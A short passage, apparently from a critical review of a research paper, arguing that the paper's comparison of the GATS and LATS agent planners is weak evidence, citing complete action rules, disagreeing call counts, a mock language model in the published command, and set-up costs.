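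This is weak evidence for the method. GATS had complete rules for every action in these tasks, while LATS relied on the language model to predict what each action would do. A simple greedy planner with the same kind of complete information also solved all 100 tasks without any language-model calls. The paper reports 37 calls for LATS in one table and about 60 in another, and the published command for repeating the main experiment uses a "mock" language model.

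GATS also made about 50 calls during set-up. That averages half a call per task over 100 tasks, but if GATS ran only one task, set-up alone would take more calls than LATS used. For domains without complete rules, the paper projects that about 10% of predictions would need a language model. Since GATS can make well over a hundred predictions per task, it could need a dozen or more calls for each new task, unless it had stored the answers from earlier tasks.
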